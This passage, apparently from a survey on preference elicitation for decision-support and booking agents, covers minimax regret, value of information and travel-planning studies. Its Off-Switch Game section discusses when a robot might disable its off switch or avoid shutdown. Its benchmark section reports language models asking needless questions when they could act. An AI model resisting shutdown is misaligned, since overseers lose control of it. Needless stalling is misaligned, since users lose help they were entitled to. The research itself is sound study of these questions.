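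Both rules pick flight B for the same reason. Choosing flight A could lose up to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and choosing flight B could lose up to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so minimax regret favours A exactly when the midpoint of the range is above 0.7. That midpoint is also the mean of a uniform prior, so the two rules always agree when there are two options and a separate range for each outcome.

The two rules can choose differently when the prior is lopsided. If u is 0.8 for 90% of travellers and 0.4 for the rest, the mean is 0.76 and the system should book A, which has an expected loss of 0.03 against 0.09 for B. If the system still considers the whole range from 0.4 to 0.9, minimax regret picks B, as before. Tripling the expected loss is hard to justify when the data are good. But if the data came from business travellers and this traveller is on holiday, B's smaller maximum loss may be a good reason to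 choose it.

### Does everyone's scale match?

The average also depends on the scale of each possible utility function. Doubling every number in a function leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. Suppose u, the traveller's utility for flight A, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4, and the designer doubles only the first function. Flights A and B are then worth 1.8 and 1.4 on the first function, and 0.4 and 0.7 on the second. The averages are 1.1 for A and 1.05 for B, so the system books A instead of B, although both functions still describe the same preferences.

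In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) used the axioms of decision theory to examine when such averages lead to sensible decisions. The condition is that all the possible functions agree on which outcome is best, which is worst, and the utility of each. The system can then treat a booking as a two-stage gamble. For flight A, the first stage determines which function is the traveller's, with an even chance of each. The second replaces the late arrival with the standard gamble that is equally good for her, which has a 0.9 chance of arriving on time under one function and a 0.4 chance under the other. Flight A is therefore as good as a 0.65 chance of arriving on time, which is worse than flight B's 0.7 chance.

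The argument works only if arriving on time is equally good, and being stranded equally bad, under every utility function she might have. Using a scale from 0 to 1 assumes this but does not justify it. Medical researchers have tried to fix a common lower end by including the patient's own death among the outcomes, a common practice that Chajewska and colleagues, in their work on types of patient, say rests on the presumption that death is "equally abysmal for everyone". It is harder to think of a best outcome that is equally good for everyone.

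The possible utility functions sometimes have different best outcomes. If a system does not know whether a traveller prefers a window seat or an aisle seat, it cannot use the same seat as the top of the scale for both possible functions. It could ask her to compare being a person who loves window seats and gets one with being a person who loves aisle seats and gets one, but she cannot choose her own tastes, so it is unclear what her answer would mean.

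Minimax regret has the same weakness, because it compares a loss under one function with a loss under another. After the doubling, flight B could lose 0.4 and flight A only 0.3, so minimax regret also switches to A. The regret figures that Braziunas and Boutilier calculate therefore depend on the usual 0-to-1 scale, as averages do.

### Listing the options that remain

An older method avoids comparing the scales of different utility functions, but it may not produce a decision. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every feasible utility function and better under at least one. The system removes every dominated option and shows the user the rest. Doubling one of the utility functions doesn't change which options are dominated, because each comparison uses only one function at a time. The system can use the same linear programs as before, since d is at least as good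 as d′ under every feasible utility function exactly when PMR(d, d′, C) is zero or less.

*Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (Sage and White, 1984), a report to the US Office of Naval Research, describes a program called ARIADNE that is based on this method. Instead of giving exact figures, a user could say that an option scored between 0.2 and 0.5 on some attribute, that the attribute had a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, or only that one option scored higher than another. The program drew a diagram of which options dominated which, and she either picked an option or gave more detail. She could also rank a few options overall, and the program would work out which weights were consistent with her ranking.

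White, Sage and Dozono (1984), in *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty*, added procedures for finding which of a user's statements contradict each other. Boutilier and colleagues' method has no such procedures because they assume that users answer consistently.

Sage and White observe that in most situations more than one option is left at first. For the two flights, the program would show the traveller both. That is useful if she wants to make the final choice herself, but an agent told to book a flight needs a way to choose between them. Wang and Boutilier adopted minimax regret partly for this reason. With it, a system can act before it can prove which option is best, and can calculate how much the user might lose.

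An undominated option may still never be the best one. Suppose a third flight, C, has a 40% chance of arriving on time, a 40% chance of arriving late and a 20% chance of leaving the traveller stranded. Its expected utility is 0.4 + 0.4u.

| Flight | Worth if u = 0.4 | Worth if u = 0.9 | Worth at the mean, u = 0.65 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
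| C | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

Flight C beats A when u is low and beats B when u is high, so neither A nor B dominates C. But for every value of u, A or B is better than C. Decision analysts therefore have a stricter test, potential optimality, which keeps an option only if it is best under some feasible utility function. *Extended methods for identifying dominance and potential optimality in multi-criteria analysis* applies linear programming to both tests when the weights and the scores are both imprecise. The stricter test removes C, but the system still cannot choose between A and B.

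### Is minimax regret too cautious?

Minimax regret picks flight C, the one flight this traveller would never choose if she knew her utilities exactly. The average picks B. C is never more than 0.14 worse than the best flight, but with a uniform prior its expected loss is 0.08, twice that of B.

Critics have long considered the rule too pessimistic. Leonard Savage, the statistician who introduced it for decisions under uncertainty about the world, could not give it a "categorical" defence, according to Boutilier and colleagues. A Bayesian would say that someone who doesn't know the probabilities should estimate them as well as possible and then maximize expected utility. Otherwise a very unlikely value of u can determine the booking.

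Boutilier and colleagues reply that good priors are often unavailable. It is hard to describe how utility functions differ across a wide variety of users, and calculations with such a prior usually need approximations. Ranges are easier to obtain and keep up to date. Boutilier and colleagues add that a choice that is good on average is "cold comfort" to a user for whom it turns out badly. Some companies that used automated elicitation for purchasing complained about this. They did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds were low, and asked for a guaranteed limit on what they could have saved by answering more questions. Maximum regret provides that limit and is also an upper limit on the expected loss under any prior confined to the same feasible set.

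But the guarantee holds only if the set contains the user's true utility function. If the traveller answered an earlier question wrongly and her u is really 0.3, she would lose 0.4 by booking flight A, more than the guaranteed maximum of 0.3. Boutilier and colleagues do not account for such errors or for the effects of question wording. The companies that wanted guarantees were therefore getting weaker ones than they may have thought, though their preferences about money were probably easier to state accurately than a patient's preferences about her health.

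Their best reply to the charge that minimax regret is too pessimistic is that the system doesn't have to act on its first set of utility ranges. It can use minimax regret to decide whether it knows enough, and ask another question if it doesn't. Once the maximum regret is very small, the option it picks is nearly the best one, so it matters little whether another rule would have picked a different one.

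Another objection is that the rule can change its choice between two options when a third is added, even if it does not pick the third. Suppose the airline adds flight D, which always arrives on time but at a distant airport, with a utility anywhere between 0.3 and 0.85. The maximum regret for C is now 0.85 − 0.56 = 0.29, which occurs if u is 0.4 and the distant airport suits the traveller well. B can fall short of D by at most 0.15, so its maximum regret is still 0.2. The maximum regret is 0.6 for D and 0.45 for A. The system therefore switches from C to B, even though it does not book D. A system that used averages would have chosen B both times.

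This looks irrational if the system's task is to rank the flights on their merits, but less so if it is to limit what the traveller loses by not getting the best flight available, because adding D changes what the best flight might be. However, a seller could influence a booking by adding options that nobody will take. Here, one answer about a gamble at 0.7 removes the problem, because the system then makes the same booking with or without D.

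## Which question should the system ask next, and when should it stop asking?

With only two flights to choose from, we could easily see that the system should ask about a gamble at 0.7. With more options and more unknown utilities, the right question is harder to identify, so the system needs a way to measure how much each possible question would help.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information of a question is the expected utility the system can achieve after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus what it can achieve now. The decision analyst Ronald Howard published a theory of it in 1966. For a yes-or-no question q,

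VOI(q) = P(yes) × V(yes) + P(no) × V(no) − V(now),

where V is the expected utility of the best option given what the system knows at that point.

Suppose every value of u from 0.4 to 0.9 is equally likely. Without asking anything, the system books flight B, which is worth 0.70. If it asks whether u is above 0.7, there is a 40% chance that the traveller says yes. In that case, flight A is worth 0.8 on average, and the system books it. If the traveller says no, it books B. The expected utility is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74, so the question is worth 0.04. Other questions about u are worth less.

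| Is u above... | Chance of yes | Worth of flight A after yes | Expected utility if the system asks | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 50% | 0.775 | 0.7375 | 0.0375 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The question at 0.65 halves the range, so it reveals the most about u. But it is worth slightly less than the question at 0.7, because a traveller with a u of 0.68 would say yes and get the wrong flight. The question at 0.5 is worth nothing, since flight B is at least as good as A on average after either answer. The question at 0.7 removes the whole expected loss from booking B without asking, which was also 0.04. It does this even though u could still be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 after a yes.

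The value of information is never negative for a system that is free to ignore the answer. Asking can still be a mistake, but only because it uses up the user's time and patience.

### Asking until the expected loss is small

Chajewska and colleagues built their program around this measure. It starts from a prior over utilities and repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy under the current distribution.
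2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending that strategy. If the loss is below a threshold set in advance, recommend it and stop.
3. Otherwise, find the standard gamble with the highest value of information and ask about it.
4. Rule out every utility function that contradicts the answer, and return to step 1.

A traditional interviewer keeps asking about one outcome until she finds the point of indifference. This program often moves to a different outcome after a single answer, because the decision may not require more information about the first one.

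Chajewska and colleagues prove that step 3 requires checking only a few probabilities for the gamble, even though the probability can be any number from 0 to 1. If the utilities are independent of each other, the expected utility of each strategy is a straight line when plotted against the utility of one outcome. The best question about that outcome always uses a probability at which two of these lines cross, which is 0.7 for the two flights. The number of strategies that can be best for some value of the utility is no larger than the number of nodes in the decision tree, which keeps the list of questions manageable.

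They tested the program on 51 of the utility functions that Kuppermann collected from pregnant women, using a model of prenatal testing with 108 outcomes. At five gambles per outcome, full elicitation would take 530 questions. The researchers estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women and ran the program on the rest, then rotated the groups. They repeated this for every age of the mother, with a looser and a stricter stopping threshold.

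| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions, depending on age | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss, depending on age | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The 20 questions were on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference, so most of them should also have been easy to answer.

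The largest losses are more worrying, since a loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the distance from the worst outcome to the best. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it did not tend to stop too early. But an expected loss is an average over everyone who might have given the same answers, and a woman with unusual utilities can lose far more than the average. Such losses were harder to avoid because Chajewska and colleagues had too few utility functions in their database to estimate how utilities vary together. The program therefore could not use an answer about one outcome involving Down's syndrome to learn about the others.

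### Choosing questions by regret

A system that uses minimax regret can compare questions by how much their answers would reduce the user's largest possible loss. But each question has two possible answers, which may reduce that loss by different amounts. Wang and Boutilier tried three ways of combining these amounts.

The differences appear when the traveller has a third flight to consider. Flight E costs the same as A and B but gets her there a day early, which has a utility v, also between 0.4 and 0.9. Flight B could be up to 0.2 worse than either of the others, while A and E could each be up to 0.5 worse than the best flight. The system would therefore book B, with a minimax regret of 0.2.

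- Maximin improvement judges a question by its less helpful answer. If the traveller says that u is low, flight E might still be worth 0.9, so B could still lose 0.2. The same is true of questions about v. Every question has an answer that leaves the regret at 0.2, so the system stops. Yet asking whether u and v are above 0.7 could prove that B is the best flight.
- Maximum average improvement takes the plain average over the two answers. It picks a gamble at 0.9, because a u above 0.9 would make A the best flight for certain. But the system already knows that u is no higher than 0.9. The answer has to be no, nothing changes, and the system asks the same question again.
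- Maximum expected improvement weights each answer by its probability, treating every value in the range as equally likely. It picks a gamble at 0.8. There is a 20% chance of a yes, which would cut the minimax regret to 0.1.

Wang and Boutilier prove that maximum expected improvement can't stall in either of these ways. While any regret remains, some question has a positive expected improvement, and at least one answer to the chosen question will lower the regret. The assumed probabilities affect only the choice of questions. If they are wrong, the system may ask more questions than necessary, but its guarantee about the largest possible loss still holds.

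In the researchers' first test, an agent bid in three auctions at once. It could make a low, medium or high bid in each, which gave 27 possible decisions, and the user could end up with any of eight sets of goods. The researchers drew 40 utility functions at random and allowed up to 40 questions for each. With maximum expected improvement, the guaranteed limit on the loss fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. Maximum average improvement often stalled and reached only 0.18, which was worse than asking random questions. Maximin improvement stalled within five questions every time, leaving an average limit of 0.8 and an average actual loss of 0.3.

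Under maximum expected improvement, the actual loss was much smaller than the guarantee. It fell below 0.1 within five questions and almost to zero within 20, so most of the later questions only helped prove that the decision was already good. Those questions may be worthwhile for a company that wants a guarantee, but not for someone who just wants a reasonable choice. Maximum expected improvement also did best with four auctions, 81 decisions and 16 sets of goods, where random questions fell behind maximum average improvement.

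The other test used 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco, with 64 possible outcomes. A user's total utility was her utility for the outcome minus the fare. Maximum expected improvement again easily beat random questions. Wang and Boutilier then drew users whose utilities clustered around typical values, and gave the system a rough prior that reflected this. The system found the best flight for every user within four questions. With a uniform prior, which ignored the clustering, it needed more questions but still reduced regret very quickly.

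### Questions about billions of cars

Calculating the improvement from every possible question takes too long in the car-rental problem, where each calculation involves a search through nearly 62 billion configurations. Boutilier and colleagues looked for simpler rules. The simplest, "halve largest gap", finds the utility parameter with the widest range and asks whether it lies above the midpoint. With n parameters, it guarantees a minimax regret of at most ε after

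n × log₂(m / ε)

questions, where m is the widest range in each local term, added up over all the terms. The reason is that regret can't exceed m, and n questions are enough to halve every range. But halving this limit once could take 150 questions in the car-rental problem, or 435 by the researchers' other count of its parameters. The rule also wastes questions on cars that nobody makes.

Their "current solution" rule considers only the car the system would recommend now and the alternative that could exceed it in value by the most. The system picks the parameter with the widest range among those that determine the two cars' values, and asks about its midpoint. If the answer raises the lowest possible value of the recommended car or reduces the highest possible value of the alternative, the largest possible gap between them shrinks, and the minimax regret usually falls too. For flights A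 and B, the system would ask about a gamble at 0.65. If the traveller says no, B is certainly best. If she says yes, the system switches to A, which could then be worse than B by at most 0.05.

In the car-rental test, minimax regret started at about 18% of the value of the best car. Under the current-solution rule, it fell below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160, averaged over 45 simulated customers. In the house-buying problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. The halve-largest-gap rule did poorly in the car-rental test. On problems small enough for the system to evaluate every possible question, the current-solution rule did almost as well as choosing the question with the largest average reduction in regret.

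The rule took an average of 83 seconds to choose each question about cars. A version limited to five seconds chose questions that were virtually as good. Another rule did nearly as well in a tenth of a second, by asking about the car with the highest possible value and the car with the highest guaranteed value.

Customers may not be willing to answer this many questions. At 20 seconds per gamble, 80 questions take about 27 minutes and 160 take 53. Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 may be too many for ordinary shopping, but consider that number reasonable when the stakes are high.

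In all of these tests, the programs computed the answers from utility functions, either Kuppermann's recorded ones or ones drawn at random, so every answer was correct and no simulated user grew tired. Real users' answers would probably be least accurate under rules that keep asking about midpoints, because each new midpoint tends to be closer to the user's point of indifference. The tests show how many correct answers a system needs, but not how well it would do with answers from real users.

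### Looking more than one question ahead

All these rules judge a question as if the system had to decide immediately after the answer. This shortcut, which researchers call myopic, can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Boutilier illustrates the problem with six outcomes that we can picture as a ring. Two neighbouring outcomes each have a utility of about 0.95 for the user, and the other four each have a utility of about 0.05, but the system does not know which two she prefers. It can choose any pair of neighbours, which gives her an even chance of each, or a safe alternative worth about 0.75.

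Before any questions, each pair is worth only 0.35 on average, so the safe alternative, worth 0.75, is best. Suppose the system asks about one outcome and learns that she loves it. The other outcome she loves must be on one side of it or the other. Choosing one of the two possible pairs is now worth 0.95 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, or 0.725 on average. The safe alternative is still better, so this question has no value by itself, and neither does any other. A system that asks only if the next answer could change its decision will therefore ask nothing and choose the safe alternative. But if answers are reliable, three questions are always enough to find the right pair, which raises her utility from 0.75 to 0.95.

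Boutilier plans the whole interview at once by treating it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when the state of the world is hidden and each action may reveal something about it. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout the interview. The system's actions are questions and final decisions. Each question has a cost c(q) and produces an answer, which may be wrong with a known probability. A decision ends the interview and gives the user its expected utility.

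If P is the system's current distribution over utility functions, the value of its position is

V(P) = the larger of
- max over decisions d of EU(d, P)
- max over questions q of −c(q) + γ × Σ P(r | q) × V(P_r), summed over the possible answers r.

P_r is the distribution after answer r, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. V appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of everything the system might ask afterwards. In the ring example, Boutilier set the cost of a question at 0.02. Three questions would cost 0.06 and gain 0.20, so asking is worthwhile. The system needs no separate stopping rule, because it makes a decision as soon as deciding is worth more than asking any further question.

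This equation is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible distributions and infinitely many gambles. Boutilier approximated V with a quadratic formula that his program fitted in advance. The fitting took more than three hours on a 2002 computer for a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions, but the program could then choose each question in hundredths of a second. It asked useful sequences of questions in the ring example, but it also frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was loose. Boutilier called the results preliminary. They do not show that an approximate plan is better than a myopic rule, although an exact plan would be.

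### When another question is not worth asking

The simplest stopping rule is a threshold. Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss is small enough, and Boutilier and colleagues stop when the largest possible loss is small enough. Neither threshold depends on whether another question would help, so a user could be asked a long series of questions that barely improve the decision, just because the loss is still slightly too high.

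Alternatively, the system can compare the value of a question with the burden of asking it. The question about flights A and B is worth 0.04. If the traveller would pay $500 to arrive on time instead of being stranded overnight, the question is worth $20 to her, and the system should ask. If she would pay only $10, it is worth 40 cents, which may not justify the interruption. Boutilier's tests used penalties for asking from 0.01 to 0.08, on the same scale as the utilities. At 0.01 the system should ask the traveller about u, and at 0.08 it should book flight B without asking. These penalties were assumptions, so a stopping rule that depends on them is only as good as the designer's guess about how much people mind being asked.

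Some questions may also take more effort to answer than others. Chajewska and colleagues point out that a second question in a row about the same outcome is easier than a question that returns to an earlier outcome, and say the calculation could easily include such differences.

Considering only one booking also undervalues answers that the system can reuse. If the traveller makes ten similar trips a year and her preferences don't change, one answer at 0.7 could be worth 0.04 on every trip, so it would make sense to ask even a slightly annoying question on the first trip.

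### Letting the person decide

A system can also propose an action and let the user refuse it, as in Benavoli and colleagues' model of an assistant. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the value of proposing an action this way is a value of information. The game is a simple assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximize a person's utility but starts out uncertain about it and learns about it from what she does. A robot can take an action with unknown utility U, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

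A rational person allows the robot's action only if U, the action's utility to her, is positive. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), while the best the robot can do alone is the larger of its average U and 0. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot's estimate includes both positive and negative values of U. If she presses the off switch, the action was probably bad for her, so a robot that aims to satisfy her preferences but is uncertain what they are has no reason to disable the switch.

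Suppose the traveller already has a ticket for flight B and the agent could move her to A. The move is worth u − 0.7 to her, which is −0.05 on average, so the agent should not make it without asking. If the agent proposes the move and she decides correctly, she has a 40% chance of accepting, and gains 0.1 on average when she does. The proposal is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, the same figure as before.

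Unlike an answer to a question, her decision is binding. The agent can't ignore it if she is likely to be wrong, so letting her decide can do harm. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general way to calculate when this happens. It needs only the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. If the traveller is right with probability r either way, the proposal is worth

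0.4 × r × 0.1 − 0.6 × (1 − r) × 0.15 = 0.13r − 0.09.

This is positive only if r is above about 0.69. Below that, the agent would serve her better by leaving her on flight B without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

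Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of utility U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the expected utility gained because her interventions depend on U, and the second is the expected utility that would be lost if they were random. When the robot is almost certain about U, σ² is close to 0, so a confident assistant that doubts her judgment will not wait. This is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

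Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who knows the distribution of customers' preferences from market research, and a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as this evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

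Several of the game's assumptions are open to doubt. One is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that an AI agent may not value learning, and that even if it does, it may not be certain to learn our actual preferences. The argument depends on both conditions, since a robot that expects to be misled about the person's preferences has less reason to wait.

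The game also assumes that the person knows how good the action is. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot can have information that she lacks, and the best joint plan then sometimes has the robot avoid being switched off, even if she is perfectly rational. For example, if an agent has learned that flight B is about to be cancelled but can't tell the traveller, she may refuse a move to flight A that she would have wanted had she known. Letting the two communicate never makes the expected result worse, but if they can exchange only a limited amount of information, the robot may defer less often than it would if they couldn't communicate at all.

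*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot in an earlier version of the game never learns the person's preferences, although such learning is essential to assistance. The paper instead treats her behaviour as a signal. If a traveller turns down flight A, for example, she has revealed something about u, and the booking agent should remember it next time.

### Can language models tell when they know enough?

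An agent built on a language model usually has no explicit prior or feasible utility set, so it has to judge from the conversation whether to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment on problems for which software could compute the right response exactly. The tasks were choosing an apartment for a group, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people into stable pairs. If one action was right however the missing information was filled in, the model should take it. If each possibility could be satisfied but no single action suited them all, it should ask the question that would determine which action was right. If no action met the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

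The tasks came in pairs that looked alike, but the model should act in only one of them. In one pair, for example, both tasks leave out a preference, but it affects the choice in only one. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra chose the right type of response in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. It was wrong in 14% of the tasks where it should have acted and less than 1% of the others. For Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet, the figures were 22% and 4%. Both models nearly always asked or changed a requirement when they needed to, but they sometimes also did so when they already had enough information to act.

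Li and colleagues found that more detailed instructions helped. On half the tasks, they compared the original prompts with prompts that stated what a complete response must contain, and with prompts that also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Right type of response | Original prompt | Contents spelled out | Contents and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
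| GPT-6-Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

Working out the best action under each preference may have helped because it closely resembles the calculation that elicitation programs perform. Reminding the models that they could ask questions made little further difference. Some of the remaining errors may also reflect the difficulty of the problems, since the models made more mistakes in allocation and stable matching than in choosing apartments or scheduling meetings.

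Smaller models did much worse in a simpler test. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on local hardware. In one task, the model estimates how likely a student is to drop out and decides whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. In half of the tasks, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details, such as how many minutes the support takes. The model was then supposed to name the missing costs and make no decision.

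When asked for a direct answer, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of tasks. After training on examples, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the other five at least 93%. But the trained models still chose the wrong action in 12–27% of the tasks where nothing was missing. Five of the six models did best when Yamin and colleagues split the work between two trained copies. One copy checked whether any costs were missing and passed complete tasks to the other, which was trained only to choose an action. Together they were right in 88–99% of tasks.

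Both tests use a stricter standard than the value of information. Li and colleagues expect a model to ask whenever the answer could change the best action, even if the user would gain almost nothing. In Yamin and colleagues' test, a model must decline to act whenever a cost is missing, even if knowing that cost would hardly matter. If a student is 99% likely to drop out and failing to prevent it costs 1,000, offering support is right unless unnecessary support costs more than 99,000. A sensible assistant would offer support without asking what it costs, and Yamin and colleagues' test would count that as an error.

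## How well do travel planning systems find out what a traveller wants?

Wang and Boutilier's program found the best flight for each of its simulated travellers within four questions, but the researchers had listed all 64 possible outcomes beforehand. Nobody can list every outcome of a whole trip. The flight determines when the traveller reaches her hotel, and the hotel determines which restaurants she can walk to, so the utility of a trip is rarely the sum of her utilities for separate bookings. Delays add risk, and a mistake can cost her hundreds of dollars or lose her a day of her holiday. Fares may also rise and rooms may sell out while the system is asking questions. For this reason, a travel agent with 34 years' experience told Sun, Cao and colleagues, in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), that he suggests settling such bookings first.

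Travellers may also not know what they want until they see it. A woman in the same study saw a picture of red maple leaves while browsing social media for a trip to Japan. She then began looking for places where the autumn colours would still be out on her dates. If a system had asked for her preferences the day before, she could not have mentioned the leaves.

### Showing flights instead of asking about gambles

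An early travel program dealt with this by starting from the options. Greg Linden, Steve Hanks and Neal Lesh described it in *Interactive Assessment of User Preference Models* (1997). Their Automated Travel Assistant searched live airline data and worked in a loop:

1. The traveller enters little more than her cities and dates. The program assumes some ordinary preferences, such as for lower fares and fewer stops.
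2. It gives each itinerary a penalty between 0 and 1 for each preference, depending on how badly the itinerary violates it. It multiplies each penalty by a weight and adds them up.
3. It shows her three itineraries with low totals that differ clearly from each other, plus the cheapest trip and the best non-stop trip.
4. She chooses one or criticises what she sees, for example by saying that the return flight leaves too early.
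5. The program changes its preferences or weights to match and goes back to step 2.

This method is now called example critiquing. It works best when the examples vary, because people comment on what they can see. If every flight on the screen lands at the near airport, the traveller has no reason to mention that she can't get home from the far one. The program should show flights she might want to book, but this can conflict with learning her preferences, because five nearly identical good flights would reveal very little about them.

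Criticising a flight is easier than answering a standard gamble. The traveller doesn't have to imagine a lottery, and she can bring up something the designer never thought to ask about. But "too late" doesn't tell the program how much she would pay to arrive earlier, and comparing timetables doesn't reveal how she feels about risk. Suppose her criticisms show that she would pay $175 to arrive on time instead of late, and $500 to arrive on time instead of being stranded overnight. If every dollar is worth the same to her and she is neutral about risk, her utility for a late arrival is

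u = 1 − 175/500 = 0.65.

The system should then book flight B, which has a 70% chance of arriving on time and otherwise strands the traveller. But if she dislikes risk, she may prefer flight A, which always arrives late. The system could find this out by showing the chance of each delay next to the flight, so that she could criticise those chances too.

Linden, Hanks and Lesh put the program on the web, and more than 4,000 people used it between May and October 1996, which is a lot for a research prototype. But that figure doesn't show whether they found better flights than they would have in an ordinary list.

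### How travel agents find out

Human travel agents use a similar mixture of questions and examples. Sun and colleagues interviewed nine agents, whose experience ranged from two years to more than 40, and eight frequent travellers aged 21 to 38. In the summer of 2024, the travellers described their recent trips and then spent about half an hour using each of two AI tools, Google's Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner.

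The travellers often had trouble stating their preferences. One had a sense of the kind of hotel she wanted but called it "a rather abstract concept", and preferred to browse until she recognised a hotel that suited her. Another was looking through a list of child-friendly restaurants when she read that one was the noisiest a reviewer had ever visited. She rejected it at once because the noise would scare her child. Her requirement had been vague, but after reading the review she had something definite to check.

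The agents sent clients forms at the start, but clients often ignored the forms or left them incomplete. The agents learned more from conversation. One agent asks about memorable moments on past trips. When her clients described a meal in Paris, she concluded that food was important to them. Another asks clients who like hiking whether they mean an easy paved path or a dirt track through the mountains.

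Travel agents also question impractical requests, such as a four-day trip to the Maldives that the client would mostly spend in transit. Here the client is wrong about the options, not about her own tastes. A system that treated the request as evidence of how much she values the Maldives would draw the wrong conclusion, because she might not want to go once she knew how long the journey was.

The AI tools rarely did any of this. One traveller asked Gemini to plan a trip around a conference, and it scheduled leisure activities during the sessions. Another wanted to stay in the north of an unfamiliar destination and also see a waterfall that turned out to be in the south. Gemini included the waterfall without pointing out the conflict. These tools are more than two years old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how current agents behave.

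The travellers' and agents' comments about people's preferences are less likely to be out of date. They suggest that a system should begin with questions that the traveller can already answer and that rule out many options, such as her dates, her budget and who is coming with her. It should then show her some possibilities before asking about hotels or activities. It can leave some decisions until the trip. One traveller stopped choosing restaurants in advance after running into long waiting lists. However, the study had only 17 participants, the agents were describing their own methods, and nobody measured whether those methods gave clients better trips.

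### Four kinds of hidden preference

*AcCoRD* builds some of this behaviour into a test of language-model agents. A second language model plays the user and follows a different rule for each kind of preference:

- Hard underspecification: the user has a firm preference, such as flying direct, but reveals it only if the agent asks.
- Soft underspecification: she has a preference but would be partly satisfied without it. She says she is flexible only if the agent reports difficulty in meeting it.
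- Unachievable preference: she wants something that is not available, such as an upgrade to business class for under $150. Once the agent tells her so, she names an alternative, such as an upgrade for under $200.
- Triggered preference: she mentions it only after the agent brings up the specific feature, and a general question doesn't reveal it.

The researchers tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 shopping tasks and 100 trips. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it satisfied every preference in only 29% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the trips.

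These percentages understate the agent's ability. A trip involves about 11 preferences on average, and an agent with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each one would satisfy all 11 only 31% of the time (0.9^11). Claude's bookings earned 81% of the available score on average, and its results varied widely between kinds of preference.

| Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score | Shopping | Travel |
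|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable preference | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered preference | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for soft preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it misses a preference. Triggered preferences were much harder in shopping than in travel, probably because the shop has 1.2 million products, while each kind of travel booking has only about 14 options. An agent that describes a few flights in detail has a good chance of mentioning the feature that matters to the traveller.

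The researchers also tried making the agents ask more. Before each step, an agent had to declare whether it was uncertain about a relevant preference and, if so, speak to the user. Some of the weaker models then kept asking until they ran out of turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 57% of the trips, down from 100%. Claude averaged 7.5 messages per trip, up from 4.5, but the share of trips in which it satisfied every preference fell from 21% to 19%. Extra questions help little with triggered preferences, which the agent can discover only by describing what is available.

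### Real requests

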